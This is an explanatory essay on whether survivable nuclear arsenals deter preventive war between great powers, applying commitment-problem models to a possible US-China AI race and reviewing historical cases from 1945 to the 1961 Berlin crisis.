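# Nuclear deterrence as a barrier to preventive war between great powers

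## What preventive war and secure retaliation mean

Nuclear deterrence means discouraging an attack by threatening to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Nine states have these weapons, largely to stop an enemy from invading or from using nuclear weapons first. States have sometimes started preventive wars because they expected a rival to outgrow them and preferred to fight while they still had a fair chance. The question here is whether nuclear weapons protect a state from such an attack while it is becoming much stronger.

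An old argument in strategic studies holds that nuclear weapons deter preventive war between great powers, as long as enough of the weapons would survive an attack to devastate the attacker in return. Artificial intelligence has renewed interest in this argument. Some researchers expect the first country with very capable AI to pull far ahead of the rest, and worry that a country falling behind would use force to stop it. The United States and China, the leaders in AI development, both have nuclear weapons.

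### Preventive war and preemptive attack

A state starts a preventive war because it would rather fight now than face a stronger rival later, even though the rival is not about to attack. A state launches a preemptive attack because it believes the other side is about to strike. The political scientist Jack Levy, in *Preventive War*, separates the two by motive. Leaders who preempt do not want a war but think they have no choice and hope to gain by moving first, while leaders who choose prevention want a war soon because they fear a worse one later.

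Japan's attack on Russia in 1904 had a strong preventive motive. Russia was completing the Trans-Siberian Railway, which would let it project far more power into East Asia, enlarging its Far Eastern fleet, and fortifying Port Arthur, its naval base in northern China. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (James Fearon, 1995) reports that at the council that decided on war, Japan's chief of staff put the odds of winning at about even, and only if the attack began at once. The usual example of preemption is Israel's air attack on Egypt in June 1967. Egypt had moved its army into the Sinai peninsula and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. Israel's leaders said that Egypt was about to attack, but historians still disagree about whether it was.

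Governments like to call preventive attacks preemptive, because international law is more permissive toward a state that strikes to forestall an imminent attack. Israeli officials did so in June 2025, when Israel attacked Iran to stop it from developing nuclear weapons. Preventive force can also fall short of full-scale war, as when Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian facility in 2007. Levy writes that a leader's decision on such a limited strike depends heavily on whether the target will hit back and how soon it could rebuild.

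Scholars disagree about how often prevention has caused wars. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who thought that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. Levy cannot think of a war that the preventive motive alone was sufficient to cause. Taylor's claim is probably too sweeping, but the two views are closer than they look, because a motive can contribute to many wars without being sufficient to cause any of them.

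### The commitment problem

War destroys things that both sides value, so it is not obvious why a declining state should ever have to fight. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, compares the matter in dispute to a pie that shrinks once fighting begins. Some division of the larger, prewar pie would usually leave both sides better off than a war would. The rising and declining states should therefore be able to agree on such a division and keep to it permanently.

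A rising state can promise not to use its future strength, but it cannot bind itself to keep that promise, so the promise may not prevent war. This is called the commitment problem. Inside a country, courts and police can enforce a contract even after circumstances have changed in one party's favour, but no such authority stands above great powers. Once the rising state has grown stronger, it can demand better terms, and its now weaker rival will have to accept them or fight at a disadvantage.

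The argument holds even without malice or misunderstanding. In Fearon's version, the two governments understand each other's intentions perfectly, agree about who is stronger, and would like to avoid the losses of war. The declining state's leaders may not even expect an attack, but they fear the peace terms they will have to accept once their state is weaker.

Fearon illustrates this with Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary before 1914. As the Russian army grew, German generals feared that by 1917 they might no longer be able to win a war against Russia and France together. Even if a stronger Russia never invaded anyone, it could have pushed harder in the Balkans, where Austria-Hungary feared that Russian support for the Slavs would tear its empire apart. Russia's leaders might have liked to promise moderation there to avoid a preventive attack, but there was little point, because nobody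 could have enforced the promise once Russia was strong enough to ignore it. German leaders seem to have hoped, when the crisis began, that Russia would back down, and Fearon concludes that the fear of decline made them more willing to gamble but did not produce the war on its own.

Whether concessions can prevent war depends heavily on how fast power shifts. While it is still weak, a rising state can offer generous terms to make up for the hard terms it will demand later, but it cannot concede more than everything now in dispute. Such concessions may be enough if power shifts slowly. If a large shift is coming all at once, even conceding everything now may not make up for what the declining state stands to lose, unless war would do it great harm. Powell finds large, rapid shifts in power behind several kinds of war that scholars had treated separately, including preventive war.

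Fearon also mentions a remedy, which is for the rising state to limit or hand over some of the sources of its new strength. European powers sometimes did roughly this when they gained territory and let other powers take "compensation". A state that will not or cannot make such concessions has to rely on making an attack too damaging for the attacker.

### First strikes, second strikes and secure retaliation

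A first strike is the nuclear attack that opens a nuclear war, and a second strike is the victim's nuclear retaliation. Counterforce attacks target an opponent's nuclear forces and their command systems, such as missile silos, bomber bases, submarine ports and headquarters, while countervalue attacks target cities and industry. A disarming first strike is a counterforce attack meant to leave the victim unable to retaliate effectively. A state has a secure second strike if its nuclear forces could still inflict unacceptable damage after the strongest first strike an enemy could make.

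No one has established how much damage counts as unacceptable. A government that expected to lose its independence if it waited would presumably accept more damage than a government that expected to lose a trade dispute.

Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at the research organisation RAND, wrote in RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), "To deter an attack means being able to strike back in spite of it." He thought much American discussion of deterrence in the 1950s missed this point because it focused on the number of bombers and, later, missiles. He noted that one old bomb from an obsolete bomber might destroy a great many modern aircraft and missiles on the ground. Two years later, in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Another Look at the Importance of Overseas Bases*, he applied the same reasoning to plans for putting unprotected missiles at fixed sites abroad. These missiles would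 add to the number of American weapons, but a well-coordinated attack would probably destroy them before anyone could fire them.

A large arsenal can be vulnerable. In a hypothetical case, two countries each have 100 missiles in silos, with five warheads on every missile. Two warheads aimed at one silo have a 95 per cent chance of destroying the missile inside. The country that fires first can use 40 missiles, carrying 200 warheads, to destroy about 95 of the enemy's 100 missiles, and it still has 60 in reserve. Its victim goes from 500 warheads to about 25. Those 25 could still destroy the attacker's cities, so the attack would not count as disarming if the attacker cared about losing them. The calculation also assumes that the victim's missiles are still in their silos when the warheads land.

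A small arsenal can be much safer if an enemy cannot find it. An enemy can learn exactly where missile silos are, so these reinforced underground shafts rely on their strength to protect the missiles inside. Mobile launchers, which are large trucks carrying missiles, survive by moving and hiding. Bombers can disperse or take off before an attack arrives. Submarines are the hardest to find and can stay under water for months.

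Countries mix these differently, as Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy explained in an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. The United States has silos, bombers and submarines but no missile trucks, because the public would not have accepted them on the highways. Russia and China do use missile trucks. Britain relies on submarines alone. A mixed force is harder to destroy because an attacker has to defeat every part of it at nearly the same moment.

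Lalwani and Winter-Levy describe two ways to take away a second strike besides destroying the weapons. An attacker could disable the command and control networks (the sensors, communications and procedures through which leaders order nuclear use) or build missile defences good enough to stop whatever the victim managed to launch.

When two states both have a secure second strike, each can destroy the other's cities whoever strikes first. This mutual vulnerability does not require them to be equal in anything else. Before nuclear weapons, an army usually had to defeat the opposing army before it could do the most harm to the population behind it. Nuclear missiles can do that harm before any army is defeated. Fearon uses North Korea as an example in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). North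 Korea's population is 7 per cent of that of the United States and its economy is tiny by comparison, yet he thinks its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion, provided it deploys them so that a reasonable number would survive an attack.

### What an AI lead would consist of

In the AI case, the rising state is the leader and the declining state is the laggard. The laggard might want to attack the leading AI program, meaning the companies, data centres, chips, staff and models that put the leader ahead. A model here is the trained software, and a data centre is a building full of the specialised chips that companies use to train and run models.

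Private firms own most of this, at least in the United States, but Patell and Guest (2026) argue in *Demonstrating Restraint* that this matters less than it appears to in whether a foreign military would target it. The American government can buy what the companies make, and it has already given Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI military AI awards with a ceiling of $200 million. Its ties to them may also grow closer in future. Foreign governments may assume a close connection whether or not one exists. After DeepMind, which Google's parent company owns, built a program that played the board game Go at a superhuman level, Chinese military researchers wrote about the program's abilities as an extension of American state power.

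At the end of 2026, the strongest publicly available AI models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the leading laboratories have stronger ones they have not released. China's best models, which are also the best that anyone can download and run independently, are some months behind.

People who worry that a gap of only months could start a war are thinking of what may come next, artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence. AGI is AI that matches humans at most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. Neither term is precise, and Kreps and colleagues let each contributor choose a definition. Fearon, one of the contributors, complains that "vastly exceeds human capabilities" is more of a placeholder than a definition, since nobody can describe in advance what such a system could do.

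A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let one state impose its will on all others. Patell and Guest add that the state must be able to keep that position indefinitely. They doubt this is possible, because the leader would have to reduce the expected harm from nuclear retaliation to a level it could bear. In the AI case, the laggard's nuclear weapons therefore affect how much it has to fear if it leaves the leader's data centres alone, while the leader's own weapons may protect those data centres from attack.

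Industrial growth usually shifted power over decades, as one country built more factories and railways than another or raised a larger population. AI might shift it faster because it can help improve itself. A company with a slightly better model can use it to speed up research on the next one, which speeds up the work again. Patell and Guest mention this compounding as a reason a small lead could become much larger. If it did, the laggard could fall further behind while working as hard as before.

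Levy's account of preventive war suggests why leaders would find this alarming. A rival's sudden jump in strength, including one from a technological breakthrough, can create a preventive motive just as gradual growth can. A fast shift also leaves the declining state less time to arm, find allies or come to terms with its rival, so force becomes one of fewer remaining options. The belief that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage may do damage even if it is wrong. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) warn that an all-out race based on this belief would endanger American security.

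Military power may shift more slowly than software improves. In an example from Fearon's chapter in Kreps and colleagues, a brilliant design for a drone swarm has no military effect until somebody builds the factories, makes the drones and trains forces to use them. Each stage involves thousands of decisions by people who disagree, so a state could be years ahead in software but only slightly ahead in usable weapons. A lagging rival that looked only at the software would overestimate how quickly it was losing ground, and might attack too soon.

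## Why a survivable arsenal should rule out preventive war

Fearon and Powell trace preventive war to a promise that the rising state cannot make binding, and their explanation does not depend on what weapons the two states have. Strategists had spent decades studying how nuclear weapons affect the reasons for going to war, and many concluded that a declining state should accept its decline if the rising state could still retaliate after any attack. Combining the two lines of work gives an argument with six premises and a rough way to calculate how much nuclear risk a declining state would accept to stop a rival.

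### From Brodie to Powell

The American strategist Bernard Brodie edited *The Absolute Weapon* in 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs. Brodie expected other countries to build them too, and argued that the main purpose of armed forces would then change from winning wars to preventing them. Preventing wars would require forces that could retaliate after an attack, and Wohlstetter worked out this requirement in detail in the 1950s.

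With nuclear weapons, a state no longer had to defeat an army to reach the cities behind it, so a country losing on the battlefield kept the power to hurt the winner. The economist Thomas Schelling thought this mattered more than the size of the explosions. Fearon, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, says that treating the size of the explosions as the key change is one of the most common errors about nuclear weapons.

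Waltz (1981) made the boldest version of the argument among political scientists in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*. He distinguished defence, which makes an attack likely to fail, from deterrence, which makes even a successful attack not worth its consequences. Against a state with a nuclear deterrent, an attacker becomes more likely to provoke retaliation the closer it comes to a major victory. It can hope to get away with small gains, but these are seldom worth a war. A state considering preventive war has even less reason to fight for a small gain, because it would not stop its rival from overtaking it.

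Waltz also thought that nuclear weapons make leaders more careful. Britain and France blundered into the Crimean War in 1854 with vague plans and little information, expecting an easy victory. Kennedy and Khrushchev, by contrast, were extremely cautious during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The comparison slightly overstates how careful nuclear weapons make leaders, since both leaders had got themselves into the crisis.

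Waltz credited Robert Jervis, another political scientist, with the general idea that weapons can make states more or less secure. If the available weapons are poorly suited to conquest, neighbours have less reason to fear each other, whatever their intentions. Jervis later developed the argument in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989), and scholars now call it the theory of the nuclear revolution.

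Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, calls the theory's central difficulty the credibility problem. When both states have a secure second strike, a state that launched a massive nuclear attack would be destroyed in retaliation. A declining state might therefore attack with conventional forces and count on its rival to accept defeat rather than launch such an attack.

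Schelling argued that a state that cannot credibly threaten to start a nuclear war on purpose can still credibly threaten to make one more likely, because nuclear war can happen without anyone choosing it. Leaders do not fully control events in a crisis or a war, and each step they take can raise the chance of an accident or a misjudgement that ends in a nuclear exchange. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance* (2025) applies the idea to conventional wars, which may escalate by accident even if both governments want to keep them conventional. A declining state therefore has to worry about the chance of retaliation, which may be too high even if it is far below 100 per cent.

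### The six premises

The argument that a survivable arsenal rules out preventive war needs the following premises:

1. The rising state's nuclear forces would survive the strongest first strike in large enough numbers to do unacceptable damage.
2. The declining state's leaders believe that those forces would survive.
3. Any attack large enough to stop the rise would carry a risk of nuclear retaliation.
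4. The expected cost of retaliation, meaning its cost multiplied by its chance of happening, is greater than the cost of decline.
5. Leaders weigh the two costs in roughly this way and act on the result.
6. The declining state's own survival does not depend on keeping up with its rival.

Premise 1 excludes states that are still building their first weapons. Waltz accepted that a nuclear-armed country might be tempted to destroy a hostile country's force at that stage. How well established nuclear powers' arsenals would survive an attack is disputed, but the argument does not depend on certainty that they would. Waltz writes that "force comparisons are irrelevant" as long as no state can be highly confident of disarming another, in a passage quoted in *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, The National Interest's review of his later work.

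Premise 2 is separate because leaders act on what they believe. An enemy that mistakes a vulnerable arsenal for a survivable one will be deterred, but a survivable arsenal may fail to deter an enemy that wrongly thinks a first strike would destroy it.

Premise 3 is most convincing for an invasion. Waltz expected a state defending its own territory to care more about the outcome than a state trying to take it, which makes the defender's threat to retaliate easier to believe. The premise is much less convincing for sabotage or a strike on a single factory, because few people would expect a government to respond with nuclear weapons. A declining state might look for limited attacks that slow its rival without crossing the nuclear threshold, though the rival might not tolerate several of them together.

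Premise 5 assumes that leaders care about consequences. They do not have to be especially wise, because the possible destruction of their own cities is hard to overlook. But they could be reckless or badly informed, and Fearon notes in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues that strategists have argued since the start of the nuclear age about how much to fear such leaders.

Premise 6 concerns the declining state's own nuclear weapons. In 1906 the British battleship *Dreadnought*, with its heavier and longer-range guns, made older battleships obsolete. A country with the older ships was suddenly in danger, because battleships have to fight other battleships. Waltz, borrowing from Brodie, observed that a missile instead has to reach a city, which it can do whether or not the other side has better missiles. A state can therefore fall behind in the number and quality of its weapons and still be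 able to destroy its rival's cities.

This premise, too, depends partly on belief. In another chapter of Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that leaders' expectations about AI could matter as much as its actual capabilities. A government that feared its rival would soon be able to disarm it might attack first, even if the fear had no technical basis. Such a government would doubt that its arsenal could protect it for much longer and so would not accept premise 6.

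### When decline alone is reason enough for war

The case without nuclear weapons shows how much they must do to prevent war. In Fearon's model, two states divide something worth 1 in every period, such as control of a disputed region for a year. They value the future somewhat less than the present, so a benefit one period away is worth only a fraction d of the same benefit now. Permanent control of everything in dispute is then worth 1 + d + d² + ... = 1/(1 − d).

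The declining state would win a war with probability p1 if it fought now, but only with the lower probability p2 if it fought next period or later. The winner takes everything for good. War also costs the declining state c per period, whether it wins or loses. (Fearon himself uses the rising state's chances of victory and a single lump-sum cost, which changes the algebra slightly but leaves the reasoning the same.)

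If the declining state fights now, it can expect p1 − c per period, worth (p1 − c)/(1 − d) in total.

If the declining state waits, the most the rising state can offer it in the current period is everything, which is worth 1. From the next period on, the rising state will offer only enough to make fighting unattractive, which is the p2 − c per period that the declining state could then expect from a war. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + d(p2 − c)/(1 − d).

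The declining state prefers war if the first total is larger than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − d) and rearranging gives the condition:

**d(p1 − p2) > (1 − d)(1 − p1 + c)**

The left side is what the declining state gains in later periods by fighting while its chances are still good. The right side is what it gives up in the current period, when it could have had the whole stake without a war. The factors d and 1 − d weight the future and the present. The condition applies if p2 is at least as large as c. If the losses from war were greater than p2, the declining state could not credibly threaten to fight later, and its rival could take everything.

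Suppose d is 0.9, c is 0.2, and the declining state's chance of victory is about to fall from 60 to 30 per cent. The left side is 0.27 and the right side is 0.06, so the declining state attacks. In total, war is worth 4 to it and waiting is worth 1.9, even though its rival has offered everything it can for the current period. With the same c and d, the two states would stay at peace only if the chance of victory fell by less than about 7 percentage points.

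Powell showed that this is a case of a more general rule. Because war wastes resources, two states at peace have more to divide than the total they could expect to get by fighting, and they can share this surplus. War breaks out when the amount the rising state could expect to get by fighting grows in a single period by more than the surplus. If it grows by less, the rising state can concede enough to keep its rival from attacking.

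The more destructive a war would be, the more states gain by avoiding it. In Powell's version, fighting destroys a fixed fraction of the thing in dispute. If that fraction is one fifth, very patient states will fight when the chance of victory shifts by more than 25 percentage points. If it is half or more, no shift is large enough to make them fight, because the chance of victory cannot change by more than 100 points. A nuclear war would easily destroy that much, so two states that were certain any war between them would be nuclear would not fight over a change in power. But an attacker faces only a chance of nuclear war, and the calculation has to include that chance.

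### Adding the risk of retaliation

These figures are illustrative and chosen to make the arithmetic easy. The stake and the war are the same as before, so the whole stake is worth 10. An attack gives the declining state a 60 per cent chance of winning the stake. That chance is worth 6, and the attacker's losses total 2, so the attack is worth 4. Suppose nuclear retaliation would inflict a further loss of 100 on the attacker, ten times the value of everything in dispute. If the chance of retaliation is q, the attack is worth 4 − 100q.

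The break-even risk is the value of q at which attacking and waiting are equally good. Subtracting the value of waiting from 4 and dividing by 100 gives this risk.

If the declining state would get 1 now and nothing afterwards, the break-even risk is 3 per cent. The attacker would have to be at least 97 per cent sure of escaping retaliation, either because it had destroyed its rival's weapons or because its rival would not use them. In the original example, where the declining state kept a small share in later periods and waiting was worth 1.9, the break-even risk is 2.1 per cent. Losing all of the stake rather than most of it therefore raises the break-even risk by less than one percentage point.

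The break-even risk rises sharply if decline threatens something worse than the loss of the stake. The declining state might expect its stronger rival to invade or overthrow its government next period, a loss of 50, or 45 after discounting. Waiting is then worth 1 − 45, or −44, and the state would attack at any risk below the break-even level of 48 per cent. If it thought the disaster only 10 per cent likely, the discounted expected loss would be 4.5 and the break-even risk 7.5 per cent.

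| What the declining state expects if it waits | Value of waiting | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 now and a small share later | 1.9 | 2.1% |
| 1 now and nothing later | 1 | 3% |
| 1 now, then a 10% chance of losing 50 | −3.5 | 7.5% |
| 1 now, then a certain loss of 50 | −44 | 48% |

The percentages depend heavily on the harm assumed from retaliation. If that value were 1,000 instead of 100, each percentage would be a tenth as large, but the rows would stay in the same order. That order suggests that the most dangerous declining state is one that fears for its existence.

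Many declining states fear something milder than invasion. Fearon's example is the American-led war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991. Even if Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States. The concern was that Iraq would control enough oil to drive hard bargains with countries that relied on it. That was a strong enough reason to fight a state without nuclear weapons, but this kind of fear belongs near the top of the table, where even a small risk of nuclear retaliation would be too great.

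### Wrestling matches and auctions

So far the calculation has included only the rising state's nuclear weapons. The declining state's own weapons also affect the calculation, because they change what that state can expect to keep after its rival overtakes it. In the model without nuclear weapons, the terms a state gets depend on its chance of winning a war, so a weaker state has to accept less.

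Fearon argues in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues that nuclear weapons loosen the connection between military strength and victory. He compares a serious conflict between great powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the bigger, stronger or more skilful side tends to win even if it cares less about the result. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which the two states bid by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war or, in extreme cases, by using a few nuclear weapons. The state willing to go further wins, and a state can still raise its bid while it is losing on the battlefield.

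Powell points out that when states bid with nuclear risk, both of them run it, whereas only the winner pays in an ordinary auction. How high the risk gets depends on when the first state gives up. Powell defines a state's resolve as the highest risk of a nuclear strike it would accept to prevail. He calculates resolve by adding the value of prevailing to the loss from giving in, then dividing that sum by the value of prevailing plus the loss from disaster.

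The break-even risk is the same quantity, applied to an attack instead of a crisis. In the case where waiting yields 1 now and nothing later, prevailing is worth 4. Giving in here means waiting, so it is worth 1. Disaster is worth −96, which is the 4 gained by attacking minus the 100 lost to retaliation. The formula gives (4 − 1) / (4 + 96), or 3 per cent again.

Fearon again uses North Korea as his example of the auction. Before nuclear weapons, such a small, poor country would have needed a powerful ally to have any hope of resisting a determined great power. The United States has thousands more nuclear warheads than North Korea, yet it has been unable to make Kim Jong Un's government give up its weapons. Kim probably cares more about staying in power than any foreign government cares about removing him, so he could outbid them.

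It is hard to tell how much nuclear weapons have protected North Korea from invasion. Fearon mentions that Seoul, the South Korean capital, is close enough to the border for conventional missiles to do it terrible damage, and no one invaded North Korea between the end of the Korean War in 1953 and its first nuclear test in 2006. The example shows more clearly that a huge advantage in warheads has done little to help the United States coerce a small nuclear power.

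If Fearon is right, a declining state with a secure second strike can keep whatever it values enough to risk nuclear war over. Suppose this lets it keep half of the stake permanently, which is worth 5. An attack is worth at most 4, so the state would not attack even if it were certain there would be no retaliation. In this illustration, an arsenal that protected more than 40 per cent of the stake would remove the motive for attacking.

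Nuclear weapons therefore work against preventive war in two ways. The rising state's arsenal makes it more dangerous to attack, and the declining state has less to fear from decline because it has an arsenal of its own. The second effect could keep the peace even if the declining state thought it had a good chance of disarming its rival, because it would have less reason to try.

A state whose economy is falling behind can probably still afford a survivable arsenal. In *Nuclear myths and political realities*, Waltz (1990) argues that nuclear weapons offer security at a reasonable cost, and in another passage, quoted in The National Interest, he writes, "A minimal deterrent deters as well as a maximal one." But if the rival is getting better at finding and destroying weapons, an arsenal that was once large enough may have to grow.

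Conventional strength still matters to some extent. In *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015), Powell concedes that the standard accounts leave out the military balance largely by assumption. In some real crises, leaders seem to have faced a trade-off because using more military power would have improved their position but also raised the nuclear risk. Fearon thinks that a stronger state may be able to take marginal territory from a nuclear power that does not care enough about it. A declining state could lose a good deal this way and still be safe from conquest. Where both sides care intensely, as they might over Taiwan, they could accept a very high risk of nuclear war.

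### When nobody is sure that power will shift

The model assumes that both governments know exactly how far the declining state's chances will fall and when. Several political scientists have argued that the result changes if governments have to guess, as real ones do.

*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014) argues that most large, rapid shifts in power come from a government's decision to build new military capabilities, and few from economic growth alone. Kocher illustrates the difference in *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, a summary written when the article appeared. Japan and West Germany grew quickly relative to the United States in the 1980s, but neither built a powerful military, and Washington never treated their growth as a threat. Iran was not gaining on the United States economically, yet a nuclear weapon would have protected it from an American invasion for the first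 time.

Military programs usually take years to produce anything usable. If a rival can detect a program from the start, it can threaten to attack before the weapons are ready. A government that believes the threat will not begin the program, so power does not shift and there is no war. If the government can hide the program, it may hope to finish the weapons before anyone can react. Its rival, knowing this, may attack without conclusive evidence, and sometimes it will attack a state that has no program.

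The main historical case is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which the Bush administration launched in the mistaken belief that Iraq had an active nuclear weapons program. David Lake, another political scientist, doubted that uncertainty was the problem, objecting in a passage quoted in the comments on Kocher's summary that everyone in the administration, and nearly everyone outside it, was absolutely convinced that Iraq was developing weapons of mass destruction. If Lake is right, the case is more troubling for premise 5 than Debs and Monteiro's account implies, because leaders who are confident and wrong may not realize that they are gambling.

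Other kinds of uncertainty make war less likely. In *Peaceful Uncertainty*, states have to estimate future shifts in power from their own and their rivals' past and present capabilities. Commitment problems still cause some wars, but fewer than in models where states know future shifts in advance. In *Hedging for Better Bets*, a declining state does not know whether its rival's goals conflict with its own. Limited containment leaves a hostile rival with less to gain from pretending to be friendly, so the rival's cooperation becomes better evidence of good intentions. The declining state can then avoid preventive war even when the shift in power is large.

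These results are compatible because they concern different kinds of uncertainty. A state that suspects a secret and sudden jump in its rival's strength has a reason to act before it is sure, but one that is unsure how a visible trend will continue, or what its rival wants, has a reason to wait and learn more.

The risk of nuclear retaliation strengthens the case for waiting. In 2003 the United States attacked a country that could not reply with nuclear weapons, so even a modest suspicion could outweigh the expected losses. Against a nuclear power, the same suspicion must be weighed against the risk of losing cities. In the third row of the table, a 10 per cent chance of disaster justified accepting at most a 7.5 per cent risk of retaliation.

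The prospect of retaliation also undermines the part of Debs and Monteiro's argument in which the threat of preventive war keeps the peace by stopping a rising state from arming. That threat is hard to believe if carrying it out could start a nuclear war, so a nuclear-armed state can build up its forces openly. Kocher thought the United States could deter China from building a navy with global reach, because such a large project would be easy to see and would take decades. China has since built the world's largest navy by number of ships, and the United States did not attack. The theory of the nuclear revolution would predict this restraint, but the slow pace of the build-up might explain it just as well.

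## Preventive attacks that nuclear powers considered and rejected, 1945 to 1969

The six premises do not cover a rising state that has no nuclear weapons yet, or only a few that a first strike might destroy. The United States faced rivals in that position several times between 1945 and 1964, and the Soviet Union faced one in 1969. American officials discussed attacking and Soviet officials hinted at it, but neither country attacked.

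A secure second strike cannot explain this restraint, because the rivals did not have one. If leaders held back for other reasons, those reasons may also explain some of the peace after the great powers built survivable arsenals.

### The Soviet Union, 1945 to 1954

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs until the Soviet Union tested its first in August 1949. In June 1950 the United States had nearly 300 bombs and more than 260 aircraft that could carry them to Soviet targets. The Natural Resources Defense Council later estimated that the Soviet Union had five bombs at the time. Soviet bombers could reach the United States only on one-way flights, and the alternative was to smuggle bombs into American harbours on merchant ships.

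American officials knew that the advantage would not last. In April 1950 the National Security Council received NSC 68, a Cold War strategy paper. Paul Nitze of the State Department led the team that wrote it, as *America's Cold Warrior* recounts. The team expected the Soviet Union to have about 200 bombs by mid-1954, enough to do grave damage to the United States in a surprise attack.

Some Americans concluded that the United States should attack first. In a Gallup poll of July 1950, just after the Korean War began, 14 per cent wanted to declare war on the Soviet Union at once. The next month Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, said publicly that the country should be willing to start a war to secure peace. General Orvil Anderson, who commanded the Air War College, told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week if ordered to. The Truman administration disowned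 Matthews's speech and suspended Anderson. Marc Trachtenberg's *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988) shows that such views were common among serious people in and around the government. Buhite and Hamel's *War for Peace* (1990) traces the discussion to 1955.

Nitze's team considered preventive war and argued against it. They thought an atomic attack would badly damage the Soviet Union without forcing it to surrender, and that Soviet armies could still take over most of Europe and Asia. The United States would then face a long war that might ruin the Western European countries it wanted to protect. They also thought many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant, and that responsibility for one would be "morally corrosive".

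The team had a reason to play down the power of atomic bombs, because it was asking for a large and expensive military build-up. But a military committee had already reached a similar conclusion when the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, asked it to judge the air force's plan to bomb 70 Soviet cities. In May 1949 the committee reported that the bombing might kill 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but would not defeat the Soviet Union or stop its army from advancing quickly into Western Europe. The Soviet army therefore did more than the few Soviet bombs to deter an American attack in 1950.

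The Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device in August 1953. The Natural Resources Defense Council estimates that in 1954 the United States had about 1,700 nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union about 150. President Eisenhower worried that an endless arms race would bankrupt the United States or turn it into a garrison state. In September 1953 he wrote to his secretary of state that the country might have to consider whether its duty to future generations required it to start a war at the best available moment. In May 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs suggested deliberately bringing on a war before the Soviet thermonuclear force became a real menace. Matthew Ridgway, the army's chief of staff, objected that this violated the country's founding principles.

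In 1954, Eisenhower asked the National Security Council whether the United States should get ready to fight the Soviet Union, and said he had never raised the question as a joke. He decided against it, and by the end of the year had approved a policy that rejected preventive war. In June he told senior officers that even a victory would leave a starving and ungoverned wasteland from the Elbe to Vladivostok, and asked what they would do with it. In August he told reporters that "a preventive war, to my mind, is an impossibility today," because it would leave several cities in ruins and many thousands of people dead.

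Eisenhower's remark about ruined cities is this period's clearest statement of something like premise 4. The prospect of losing several cities was enough for him to reject preventive war, whether or not the Soviet Union could destroy the United States. He was no more favourable to war in his private remarks to the officers, where he had less reason to sound peaceful than in front of reporters.

The influence of the moral objections is harder to judge. Truman told the public in September 1950 that Americans did not believe in preventive war. In a private journal in January 1952, he drafted an ultimatum threatening to eliminate Moscow, Beijing and every manufacturing plant in China and the Soviet Union. He never sent it, and he may only have been venting his frustration over Korea. In Trachtenberg's account, the expected loss of superiority affected American policy even though both presidents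 rejected preventive war. The United States avoided confrontation in the winter of 1950, when its leaders felt unready for a general war, and accepted larger risks after it had rearmed.

### A disarming strike during the Berlin crisis, 1961

In the summer of 1961 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, threatened to give East Germany control of the routes into West Berlin. The American Prospect (1994) reports that the United States then had 185 intercontinental missiles and more than 3,400 deliverable bombs. The missile figure is probably too high, because a White House study from that September lists only 79 Atlas and Titan missiles, along with 80 submarine missiles and 30 medium-range missiles. The United States was still far ahead, as the same study put the number of Soviet missile sites at eight or fewer.

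Carl Kaysen, a Harvard economist on the White House staff, wrote *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961) because the existing war plan appalled him. That plan sent bombers and missiles against a single list of military targets and cities. Planners expected the full attack to kill 54 per cent of the Soviet population, and they expected at least 16 million American casualties. Kaysen proposed a much smaller surprise attack on the Soviet forces that could reach the United States. The president could order it if the Soviet army defeated Western troops in Germany.

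Kaysen counted 46 home bases for Soviet bombers, 26 forward bases for their flights to America, and 16 aiming points at the missile sites. The United States could strike the forward bases an hour later, which left 62 targets for the first wave. He assumed that 21 of these were close enough to another target for one bomber to hit both, so 41 bombers would be enough. If a quarter of the aircraft failed on the way, the United States would have to send 55. They would fly in low to avoid radar and drop all their first bombs within 15 minutes. Kaysen thought this wave would kill between 500,000 and one million Soviet citizens.

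Kaysen acknowledged that the Soviet Union might have missile sites that American intelligence had not found, that some bombers might be in the air or at other bases, and that submarines might be at sea. The existing war plan assumed an average 87 per cent chance that at least one weapon would explode at each target. At that rate, his raid would have missed about eight of the 62 points.

Kaysen also estimated the damage that surviving Soviet weapons could do. He put the whole Soviet force at 1,000 to 2,000 megatons (a megaton equals the explosive power of a million tons of TNT), so a raid that destroyed 99 per cent of it would have left 10 to 20 megatons. Even a few megatons on American cities would kill 5 to 13 million people, because a handful of large bombs could wipe out New York and Chicago. Kaysen hoped, though he admitted he was speculating, that the Soviet Union would not use its remaining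 weapons, since the United States would still have hundreds of bombers in reserve and would not yet have attacked Soviet cities.

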